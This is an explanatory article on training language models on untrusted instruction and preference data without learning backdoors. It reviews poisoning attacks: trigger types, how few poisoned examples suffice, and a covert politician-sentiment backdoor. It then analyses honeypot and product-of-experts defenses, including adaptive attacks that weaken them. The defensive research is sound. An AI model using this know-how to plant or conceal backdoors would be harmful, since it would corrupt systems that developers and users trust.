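# Fine-tuning language models on untrusted instruction and preference data without learning backdoors

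## How poisoned training examples plant a backdoor

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model acts normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the behavior. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding examples to the data a developer will later train on, so that training teaches the model the backdoor. Fine-tuning, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant, is an easy target because much of its data comes from people the developer has never met. Defenses that act during fine-tuning aim to let the model learn from the clean examples without learning the trigger, even though the poisoned examples are still in the data.

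The basic form of fine-tuning is instruction tuning, in which a model that can already predict text is trained further on pairs of instructions and responses. Developers gather these pairs from many sources. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples: FLAN-PaLM was trained on more than a thousand open datasets, OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that users had typed into its website, and the academic dataset Super-NaturalInstructions accepts submissions from anyone. Other developers hire annotators or download a dataset from a public hub.

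During training the model reads the instruction x and has to predict the response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly it does:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next, and each training step shifts the weights to lower it. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the response or whether it is true. In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) write the objective of a poisoned training run as two terms of the same kind. One covers the clean examples, and the other covers inputs with the trigger, each paired with the output the attacker wants. The developer minimizes both terms but is unaware of the second.

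Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant of fine-tuning that needs less compute and memory. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model computes with W + AB. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Attackers can poison these labels too.

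### What the attacker and the defender control

Researchers usually assume that the attacker can only add examples to the training set. Wan and colleagues allowed 50 to 500 poisoned examples in a much larger pool, and no access to the model's weights. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get the examples in. The attacker either publishes and promotes a dataset that a developer adopts, or works for the developer as an annotator. In both cases, the developer controls the rest of the training run, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The attacker also needs the model to keep performing well on ordinary tasks, since a developer who notices damage will discard it. It is less clear how easily anyone could do this to a commercial developer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs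 Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied how practical this is less closely than they have for the poisoning of public web pages.

The defender has full control of the training run and can drop examples, change the loss, add modules or stop early, but does not know the trigger, the target behavior, or whether the data contain any poison at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Shortcuts to Triggers* that most defenses have settings to tune, and that a defender with no trusted clean data and no known trigger cannot tune them by checking how well they block the attack. If a defense lowers accuracy, it does so on every run, including the runs that nobody attacked.

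Poisoned examples are either dirty-label or clean-label, depending on whether a human reviewer would see an error in the response. Dirty-label poison has a response that is wrong for its prompt, such as the label "positive" for a hostile film review. It works where developers ingest data without reading it. Clean-label poison has a response that would pass as correct, and does damage only because the trigger repeatedly appears with one kind of answer across many examples. Wan and colleagues note that clean-label poison would still work if the developer replaced the labels with ones written by its own staff. The distinction is less clear in open-ended text, because a fluent but slanted answer isn't wrong in the way a flipped label is. Yan and colleagues read their poisoned models' output and found the bias hard to identify without outside references.

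Prevention matters because later safety training has failed to remove some backdoors. Souly and colleagues recount that in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family two backdoors that persisted through standard post-training. Souly and colleagues reduced a backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30% with about 100 corrective examples, but those examples countered the exact behavior they had planted, which a real defender would not know.

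### Why a few examples are enough

Wan and colleagues gave an early demonstration on instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned Tk-Instruct models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with roughly 500 examples from each, and poisoned five of the ten. The poison was meant to make a model classify any text containing the trigger "James Bond" as positive. To test this, they inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks not used in training, ranging from food reviews to threat detection. With 100 dirty-label poison examples, about 2% of the data, the model classified 92.8% of those texts as positive. With 100 clean-label examples the figure was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the attack generally grew stronger with larger models and longer training.

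Instruction tuning is meant to make a model generalize across tasks, and the effect of the poison also generalized to tasks that had no poisoned examples. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tested how this spread depends on the number of tasks poisoned. They distributed 756 poisoned examples over either a few or many training tasks, this time to ruin the model's output on any task when the trigger appeared. When only two tasks were poisoned, inserting the trigger lowered scores on held-out tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost from the same insertion. When the same number of poisoned examples was spread across 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

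A toy model from the same paper helps to explain why so little poison suffices. Take a classifier that only counts words. It gives each word a weight, adds the weights up to a score s, and turns the score into a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a training example with the label "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight w is

∂L/∂w = − n/(1 + eˢ)

where n is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text. An example without the trigger has n = 0 and leaves w where it was. However much clean data the developer adds, none of it pulls the trigger's weight back down, since none of it contains the trigger. The formula also accounts for the gap between the two kinds of poison. In a text that otherwise reads as hostile, say with s = −3, the push on w is about twenty times as large as in a friendly text with s = 3. A false label therefore teaches the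 association faster than a true one.

A transformer does more than count words, but the measurements fit the toy model's main prediction, that the number of poisoned examples should matter and their share should not. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of about 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with the poisoned examples shuffled in at random. In one set of runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch into German at the trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate made more difference, with the number required rising from 20 at the highest setting to 90 at the lowest. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of a Llama run, training on the clean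 data that followed mostly removed the backdoor, though an attacker who only contributes data seldom controls the order.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behavior being taught. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a sharp threshold near 50 poisoned examples for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a more elaborate action in 161 runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, again regardless of their share of the dataset.

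No single count of poisoned examples separates safe datasets from unsafe ones, and diluting the poison with clean data is a poor defense that can even backfire. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned examples that fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean ones. Experiments on defenses also often use far more poison than an attacker needs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, tests with triggers in 10% of the examples outside the target class. A defense that must detect the poison before it can act may do well at 10% but have much less to detect at 0.1%.

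### What a trigger can look like

The early attacks used a word or a name. Later ones moved to features that are harder to point at.

| Form of trigger | What activates the backdoor | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | A string that ordinary text hardly ever contains | "cf" in the middle of a film review |
| Sentence | One fixed sentence, anywhere in the input | "The bus was on time today." |
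| Syntax | A sentence structure, whatever the words | "When the rain stopped, the children went out." |
| Style | A manner of writing | A request for a soup recipe in biblical English |
| Topic | What the input is about, in any wording | Any question about beekeeping |
| Distributed | Several parts that must all appear | "Maple" in the instruction and "harbor" in the text below it |

*Hidden Killer* (Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the syntactic trigger, which rewrites ordinary sentences into a rare template, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a short main clause, while keeping the meaning roughly intact. The style attack in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) does the same with a program that rewrites text as scripture or poetry. Such triggers leave no odd word to find. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ONION, a defense that deletes words that make a sentence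 less fluent, cut the success rate of a rare-token trigger from 98% to 19% but left a sentence trigger and a syntactic trigger both at about 93%.

Yan and colleagues went further with Virtual Prompt Injection, which uses a topic as the trigger. The attacker picks a topic and a hidden instruction, such as to describe that topic negatively. Each poisoned example pairs a normal question about the topic with an answer that follows the hidden instruction, but the instruction itself never appears in the data. After training, the model follows the instruction when answering questions about the topic and answers everything else normally, so an innocent user can trigger the backdoor just by asking about it. Yan and colleagues concede that "targeted poisoning" is the stricter name, since the trigger is the content of the input rather than something added to it, but under either name the defender has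 no fixed wording to search for.

The same study shows that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the attacker's goal. Poisoning 26 of 52,000 training examples was enough to make a quarter of the answers about one politician negative. Another hidden instruction, to insert a fixed line into any Python program, began to work only at about 260 poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues suspect that the line was harder to learn because it had nothing to do with the request and could go anywhere in the code.

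Distributed triggers are less common in experiments. Souly and colleagues mention a 2023 attack on the Alpaca instruction set that placed several triggers in different parts of the prompt.

### Reading an attack success rate

Most experiments measure attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behavior. In classification, experimenters usually take inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label, add the trigger, and count how many the model assigns to the target. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants a low ASR and unchanged clean accuracy.

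A model without a backdoor can still have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on an unpoisoned copy of SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, and then ran the attacks on it. Its ASR was 11% with a rare token, 22% with an inserted sentence, 25% with a syntactic trigger and 21% with a mixture of types. With poisoned data and no defense, the rates were 96 to 100%. The clean classifier mislabels about 9% of ordinary sentences, so most of the 11% is ordinary error that happens to give the label the attacker wants.

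*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the syntactic trigger's measured success to the rewriting itself. A program that forces a sentence into a rare structure or style often produces text unlike anything in the training data, which any model would struggle to classify. Sometimes the rewriting also changes the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes correct. Style triggers are the most affected. On SST-2, a clean model already had an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% on sentences in biblical style, and poisoning raised it to 95%. On a hate-speech dataset, poisoning with the same trigger raised the ASR by about one percentage point.

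Shen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the difference between the ASR of the poisoned model and that of a clean model on the same test inputs. By that measure, the rare-token attack on SST-2 scores 91 points, the syntactic one 73 and the biblical one 15. Their formula takes the absolute value of the difference, which suits attacks better than defenses. Some defended models have a lower ASR than the clean model, and taking the absolute value would make those defenses look worse.

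How to interpret a defended model's ASR depends on the floor, which is the ASR of a clean model. On SST-2, an ASR of 20% after a defense against the syntactic trigger is below the floor, so it is no evidence of a backdoor. With a rare-token trigger, 20% is nine points above the floor and worth investigating. On OffensEval, a dataset of offensive language where Liu and colleagues measured floors of 5 to 7%, an ASR of 20% would mean that much of the backdoor had survived.

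Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of the 52,000 instruction-response pairs in the Alpaca dataset with poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 1%. The hidden instruction was to use a more negative tone about Joe Biden. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes over the data in batches of 128. This took about 1,220 training steps, with an average of 1.3 poisoned examples per batch.

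GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers to 218 general instructions 5.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.1 for a model trained on the original data. This score is the counterpart of clean accuracy, and a developer who checked only this score would not notice the poisoning. On 200 questions about Biden, the poisoned model gave 89 negative answers (44.5%) and the clean model gave none, so the poison accounts for all 89.

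That figure is close to the most the attack could achieve, because some of the questions ask for plain facts or for achievements and leave no room for a negative answer. When Yan and colleagues gave the hidden instruction openly to the stronger model that had written the poisoned responses, it too reached an ASR of only 44%.

When the tone was reversed to favor Biden, the same amount of poison produced 93% positive answers. That figure overstates the attack's effect, since the clean model already gave 82.5% and the poison added only 10.5 points. A defense that brought the rate back to 82.5% would have undone the whole effect.

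## Honeypot classifiers that absorb the trigger

The rule that links a trigger to the attacker's answer is usually much simpler than the intended task. To judge whether a film review is hostile, a model has to combine the words into a meaning, but it can detect the string "bb" without understanding the review. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to keep the rule out of the main model. The method attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the model's lower layers and trains it to pick up the trigger first. The main model then skips every training example that the honeypot already classifies with high confidence. The developer discards the honeypot after training. The method doesn't require trusted clean data or knowledge of the trigger.

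### What the lower layers contain

Each layer of a language model computes a new list of numbers, called a representation, for every token in the text. Earlier studies of BERT, a model widely used for classifying text, found that its lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, its lower and middle layers represent syntax, and its higher layers represent meaning. A trigger made of a word, a sentence or a sentence structure should therefore be easy to recognize in the lower layers.

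Tang and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model similar to BERT. They poisoned 5% of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, using the word "bb" as the trigger in one experiment and biblical style in another. They then froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier, or probe, on the representations from one layer at a time. The probe had only one transformer layer and an output layer, so it relied mostly on what RoBERTa had already computed.

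On layers 0 to 4, the probe's loss was extremely low on poisoned sentences for both triggers and much higher on clean ones. With the word trigger, the probe had fitted the poisoned examples after about 300 training steps but still classified sentiment poorly. In a plot of the layer-1 probe's representations, poisoned and clean sentences formed separate groups, but positive and negative reviews were mixed. The poisoned sentences were also separate at every higher layer. The lower layers are useful to a defender because they contain information about the trigger but little that helps with the task.

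How quickly the full model learns an example is a much less reliable sign of poisoning. Anti-backdoor learning, a defense from computer vision, assumes that a model fits poisoned examples sooner than clean ones, so it flags the examples with the lowest loss. When Tang and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa, at most 16% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and ASR stayed between 67% and 91%. They attribute this to the upper layers of a pretrained model, which already represent meaning and so let the full model learn sentiment before it learns the trigger. A classifier that uses only the lower layers lacks this advantage in learning the task.

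### The training procedure

The honeypot has the same design as the probe and takes its input from layer 1. Only the honeypot trains during the first of ten passes over the data. The main model and the honeypot then train at the same time for the remaining nine passes, with different losses.

The honeypot's loss is generalized cross-entropy:

L_GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

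∇L_GCE = −p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q · ∇L_CE

so each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. Tang and colleagues set q to 0.5. An example with p = 0.81 then keeps nine tenths of its cross-entropy gradient, and an example with p = 0.01 keeps only a tenth. The honeypot concentrates on whatever it already finds easy, which at layer 1 is mostly the poison.

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced this loss for training image classifiers on data with many wrong labels. The gradient of cross-entropy contains the factor 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. This gives most weight to the examples the model gets wrong, and in noisy data many of those are mislabeled. The loss 1 − p avoids the problem, but training with it is very slow. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in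 100 classes, it reached 38% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, a level that cross-entropy exceeded in seven. Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two that gives less weight than cross-entropy to hard examples, since those are likely to be errors. Tang and colleagues use it to make the honeypot learn the poisoned examples, which are the easy ones in the lower layers.

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.7 made the honeypot learn the poisoned examples faster and increased its loss on clean ones, which widens the gap the defense relies on. Very large values of q made training unstable.

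The main model uses ordinary cross-entropy, but only on examples that pass a test. For each example x, the procedure computes the ratio

W(x) = L_H(x) / L̄_T

where L_H(x) is the honeypot's cross-entropy loss on x and L̄_T is the main model's average loss over the last 100 training steps. If W(x) is above a threshold c, which Tang and colleagues set at 0.1, the main model trains on the example as usual. Otherwise the example gets a weight of zero.

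Suppose the warm-up has just ended and the main model's average loss is 0.69, about what a two-class model scores by guessing. The honeypot's loss is 0.01 on a poisoned review and 0.65 on a clean one. The poisoned review has W = 0.01/0.69 ≈ 0.014, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the main model skips it. The clean review has W = 0.65/0.69 ≈ 0.94, so the main model trains on it. At this stage, the procedure drops an example only if the honeypot's loss on it is below 0.069, which means that the honeypot gives the example's label a probability above 93%.

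As the main model learns the task, its average loss falls and W rises. When the average is 0.2, W is 3.25 for the clean review and 0.05 for the poisoned one. Tang and colleagues describe this as a feedback that favors clean examples, and in their measurements W kept climbing for clean examples and stayed low for poisoned ones. But if the average covers all examples from the last 100 steps, its fall also raises W for poisoned examples. At an average of 0.05, the poisoned review would have W = 0.2 and return to the training set, unless the honeypot's loss on it had dropped below 0.005. The honeypot's loss on poisoned examples therefore has to stay far below the main model's average loss throughout the run.

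### Results on text classifiers

Tang and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on SST-2 with RoBERTa-base, averaging three runs for each. The table includes moderate fitting, the best of the five rival defenses on every trigger. Moderate fitting limits how far the model can adapt to the data.

| Trigger | ASR, no defense | ASR, moderate fitting | ASR, honeypot | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, honeypot |
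|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | 16.4% | 6.6% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Sentence | 100% | 52.2% | 7.7% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Style | 100% | 60.5% | 20.9% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Syntax | 100% | 59.1% | 22.9% | 94.5% | 93.3% |

The word, sentence and syntax figures are no higher than the ASR that Liu and colleagues measured on SST-2 for a classifier without a backdoor, so there is little sign that the model learned those backdoors. Accuracy fell by one to two points. Results on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, were almost the same.

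The defense did less well on OLID, a dataset of offensive language. With RoBERTa-base, the word trigger succeeded on 11.5% of inputs and the sentence trigger on 4.8%, but the style trigger still succeeded on 29.2% and the syntactic trigger on 28.4%. Triggers succeeded 5 to 7% of the time on clean models tested on similar data, so part of the style and syntactic backdoors probably survived.

### Settings that can break the defense

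The honeypot works only if it is attached to a low enough layer. With word triggers on SST-2 and IMDB, Tang and colleagues kept ASR below 10% when they attached the honeypot to any of layers 0 to 3, but ASR rose noticeably at layers 4 to 6. The representations at those layers contain more of the information the task requires, so the honeypot starts to classify clean examples easily too, and the difference between the two losses shrinks.

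The honeypot also needs enough time to learn the trigger before the main model starts training. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 100% after a warm-up of 100 or 200 steps, but fell to 8.6% with 400 steps. On IMDB, 200 steps were enough. The change is abrupt because a honeypot that has not yet learned the trigger lets all the poison through, and the main model then learns the backdoor as usual.

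The threshold c has a safe range, but not a wide one:

| Threshold c | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 ASR | IMDB accuracy | IMDB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.6% | 34.6% | 93.4% | 46.3% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 6.5% | 93.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.2 | 93.3% | 6.3% | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.4 | 83.5% | 13.4% | 87.3% | 18.6% |
| 0.8 | 67.1% | 30.3% | 63.1% | 34.8% |

At a threshold of 0.05, half the default, the cutoff is so lenient that some poisoned examples stay in the training data. The developer would probably miss this, because accuracy looks perfect and only a test with the trigger, which the developer does not have, would expose the problem. At 0.8, ASR is high because the procedure has discarded so much clean data that the model misclassifies a third of ordinary reviews. Those errors alone would produce an ASR of about 30%, even without a backdoor, and a developer would notice them in ordinary testing.

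In one ablation, Tang and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing cutoff with a smooth curve, a sigmoid of W − c, and ASR barely changed, rising from 6.6% to 6.8%. In the worked example above, a plain sigmoid would give the poisoned review a weight of 0.48 and the clean one 0.70. The result is hard to explain with weights like these, because halving the influence of poison that makes up 5% of the data should not be enough to stop a backdoor. They may have used a steeper curve than the formula implies.

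For the word trigger, ASR stayed between 6.3% and 7.8% as the poisoning rate varied from 2.5% to 12.5%. For the style trigger, Tang and colleagues write that ASR remains under 15%, but their table shows 24.0% at a poisoning rate of 7.5% and 28.7% at 12.5%. These higher figures are also consistent with the 20.9% in their main results.

More poisoned examples give the honeypot more to learn from, but more of them can also slip through. If 5,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000 were poisoned, a honeypot that caught 98% of them would leave 100 in training. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with fewer than that. The honeypot therefore has to catch nearly all the poison, even if it wrongly flags many clean examples.

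### Which clean examples the main model loses

The cutoff depends only on how easily a shallow classifier predicts the label, and some clean examples are easy too. Layer 1 features may be enough to classify a one-line review that calls a film "awful". Before the honeypot, researchers studying dataset bias built similar methods to find such examples. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) trains a copy of the model briefly on a small random subset, and treats examples as potentially biased if this weak copy gets them right with high confidence. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) places a simple classifier on the main model's intermediate layers and trains both at once, with each reweighting the other's examples. Both methods aimed to stop models from relying on innocent shortcuts in data that nobody had poisoned, and the 2021 method improved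 results on three language-understanding tasks.

Losing easy clean examples does not always harm a model and can even make it more robust. Hard clean examples stay in the training data because the honeypot's loss on them is high. Mislabeled examples usually stay at full weight for the same reason.

Rare clean examples stay in the main model's training data if they are too few or too varied for the honeypot to learn, but they may be excluded if they share a simple feature that always goes with the same label. Suppose a company trains a model to sort support tickets, and 2,000 of the tickets contain the same error code and all belong under "billing". The honeypot would learn the code just as it would learn a trigger, and the main model would never train on those tickets. Nothing in the losses distinguishes a trigger from a legitimate rule of this kind. Poison that is too scarce for the honeypot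 to learn also stays in the data, because it looks the same as rare clean examples.

Average accuracy can hide such a loss, since a rare pattern contributes few test examples. The accuracy figures above also come from poisoned training sets, whereas most developers who adopt the defense would run it on clean data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that most did not discuss how the defense affects a model that nobody has attacked.

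### Whether the assumption holds beyond small classifiers

The method depends on the assumption that shallow features make the trigger easier to learn than the task. If that is false, the honeypot either misses the poison or captures clean data too. Work on shortcuts that no attacker planted supports the assumption. *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (2023) reports that low and high layers both encode the biased features, but low layers encode fewer of the features the task needs.

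Studies of generative models mostly agree that early layers are important for processing triggers made of fixed words. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) examined backdoors that make a model produce toxic language. The components that mattered most were the word embeddings and the early layers' MLP modules, which process each token separately. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a trigger that makes a model continue English text in French. Attention heads combine the trigger's tokens within the first 10 to 20% of the layers. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for language do not detect, and the last layer converts it into French. In a 32-layer model, 10 to 20% means roughly layers 3 to 6, so a honeypot might have to be placed somewhat higher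 than layer 1.

Detecting a trigger is easier than stopping the behavior it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identifies internal features in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but switching off the features in the attention and MLP components rarely stopped the behavior. This is a serious problem for repairing a trained model by deleting its trigger detectors, but it matters much less for a honeypot, which only has to recognize poisoned examples well enough to keep them out of training.

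Chat models give more reason for caution about assuming that a honeypot in the lower layers can detect the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studies a version of Llama-2-7B-chat whose backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests. By layers 11 and 21, the representations of triggered requests have moved away from those of harmful requests without the trigger and toward those of harmless requests. These measurements do not refute the assumption, because they do not show whether a classifier could have detected the trigger at layer 1. But they suggest that the processing that matters in such a model happens well above the layers where a honeypot would sit.

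Tang and colleagues tested only classifiers. Text generation raises a further difficulty because each example has many output tokens instead of one label, and the attacker may care about only a few of them. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, ten of which belong to a line the attacker wants inserted. If the honeypot predicts those ten with a loss of 0.01 each and the other 90 with an average loss of 1.5, its average loss over the whole answer is 1.35. If the main model's average is 1.5, W is 0.9 and the example stays in, although the honeypot has learned the attacker's line almost perfectly. Applying the cutoff token by token might help, but it would also remove the many harmless tokens that any shallow model can predict. A trigger defined by topic is even harder to catch, since recognizing it may take as much understanding as the task does.

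### Adaptive attacks and independent tests

Tang and colleagues borrowed the attacks for their adaptive tests from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). Qi and colleagues designed these attacks to defeat a different kind of defense, which looks for a separate cluster of poisoned examples in an image classifier's final representations and deletes it. The attacks make the link between trigger and label weaker or less uniform, so that the poisoned examples form a less distinct cluster.

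| Change to the sentence attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| As little poison as still gives 90% ASR | 90.1% | 7.6% |
| Correct labels on half of the triggered examples | 93.9% | 18.3% |
| Only part of the trigger during training | 100% | 10.2% |
| All of these combined | 91.2% | 24.9% |

These tests are only moderately demanding. All four used an inserted sentence, which the honeypot handles well. The combined attack still more than tripled the ASR of the ordinary sentence attack, from 7.7% to 24.9%, although it was not designed to evade a honeypot. An attacker who knew about the honeypot would more likely choose a trigger that is hard to recognize from the lower layers, and style and syntax triggers already reach an ASR of 21 to 23% without further effort. A purpose-built attack could well exceed 24.9%, the highest ASR among the attacks tried. Abad and colleagues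 found that about 58% of the defenses in their review considered an adaptive attacker, and warned that doing so is not enough to show that a defense works.

The honeypot performed worse in an independent comparison. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested it on BERT-base as one of nine defenses they compared with their own. The table shows their results beside those Tang and colleagues reported for the same model.

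| Dataset | Trigger | ASR, original paper | ASR, independent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Word | 10.9% | 19.0% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| SST-2 | Style | 25.9% | 19.0% |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 29.0% | 43.7% |
| OLID | Word | 12.7% | 22.7% |
| OLID | Sentence | 5.6% | 21.8% |
| OLID | Style | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| OLID | Syntax | 30.1% | 42.7% |
| AG News | Word | – | 20.1% |
| AG News | Sentence | – | 18.4% |
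| AG News | Style | – | 33.7% |
| AG News | Syntax | – | 45.5% |

Seven of the eight comparable figures are worse in the independent run. The exception, the style trigger on SST-2, is weak evidence because the undefended attack reached only 55% there, against 100% in the original experiments. Jiang and colleagues had no particular reason to tune a competing method, and this one is sensitive to the threshold and the warm-up, so a poor setting could explain part of the difference. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would also risk choosing a poor setting.

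AG News, which has four news topics, is the most informative of the three datasets. The honeypot left ASR at 18 to 45%, while a clustering defense in the same comparison brought it below 4% for every trigger. A clean model's ASR must therefore be low, so a good part of each backdoor survived the honeypot. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point, which is somewhat surprising because a few words often reveal a news item's topic, and this could have led the honeypot to discard much of the clean data.

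Trap and Replace, the closest computer-vision counterpart to the honeypot, has also proved unstable. It adds an easily trained branch to an image classifier to catch the backdoor, then retrains part of the network on a small clean dataset. When Abad and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, ASR fell to about 7% with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% with a vision transformer, which is closer in architecture to a language model.

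Very low poisoning rates remain the least tested case. Jiang and colleagues put a sentence trigger in just 0.7% of SST-2 examples and reached an attack success rate of 92%. Moderate fitting reduced it to 38%, and five other existing defenses left it at 89% or more. They did not test the honeypot, so the main evidence for it at low rates is the 7.6% attack success rate that Tang and colleagues measured themselves.

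## Product-of-experts training with a weak partner model

Liu and colleagues propose denoised product of experts (DPoE), a defense that trains the main model together with a weaker partner and computes the loss from their combined prediction. If the partner already predicts an example's label with confidence, the combined prediction is nearly right, so the main model learns little from that example. A honeypot keeps suspicious examples out of the main model's training, whereas DPoE keeps every example but changes how much the main model learns from each. After training, the developer keeps the main model and discards the partner.

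The method comes from research on dataset bias. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) multiplied the predictions of a base model by those of a second model that saw only the biased features of the input. That requires knowing the bias. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so Liu and colleagues use a weak partner model instead. It has only the first few layers of the main model's architecture, so it is likely to pick up a trigger before it learns the task.

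### How the partner shrinks the gradient

Let p be the main model's probabilities for the classes and b the partner's. The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

For each class, let p be the main model's probability and b the weak partner's. The combined prediction p̂ is p multiplied by b^β, rescaled so that the results for all classes sum to 1. The exponent β controls how much the partner counts. Both models train on the cross-entropy loss of p̂.

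In ordinary training, the gradient pushes up the main model's score for the given label with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model assigns to that label. In product-of-experts training, the strength is 1 minus the combined probability. The table shows this calculation for two classes with β = 1. All probabilities are for the label given in the training data.

| Training example | Main model | Partner | Combined | Push without partner | Push with partner |
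|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, partner guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean, partner wrong | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Poisoned, main model undecided | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned, main model leaning to the true label | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Poisoned, main model sure of the true label | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, a partner that assigns 99% probability to the poisoned label reduces the main model's gradient on that example to one-fiftieth of what it would be without the partner. A partner that assigns equal probability to every label leaves the gradient unchanged, and one that predicts the wrong label for a clean example increases it.

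The last row shows that once the main model is as sure of the true label as the partner is of the false one, the two cancel out and the false label again pushes with half its full strength. The same example also trains the partner, which should make it more confident and reduce the problem. Raising β from 1 to 2 also helps, reducing the push in the last row from 0.50 to 0.01. But the main model then learns less from easy clean examples too. If the partner is 90% sure of a clean label and the main model is undecided, the same change in β reduces the push from 0.10 to about 0.01. In Liu and colleagues' tests on OffensEval, ASR and accuracy changed only slightly over a range of β.

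### Why flipped labels need denoising

In research on dataset bias, an easy example usually has the right label, so a small remaining push does no harm. Dirty-label poison has the wrong label, so whatever push remains teaches the main model an error. Liu and colleagues poison 20% of the data for syntactic triggers, which makes close to one label in five false. They therefore add one of four methods for learning from noisy labels:

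- R-Drop runs the main model twice on each example, with different units randomly switched off, and penalizes differences between the two predictions.
- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the given label with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over the other classes.
- Symmetric cross-entropy adds a loss term that treats the model's own prediction as the truth and measures how far the given label is from it.
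- Reweighting reduces the weight of examples that the partner predicts with high confidence.

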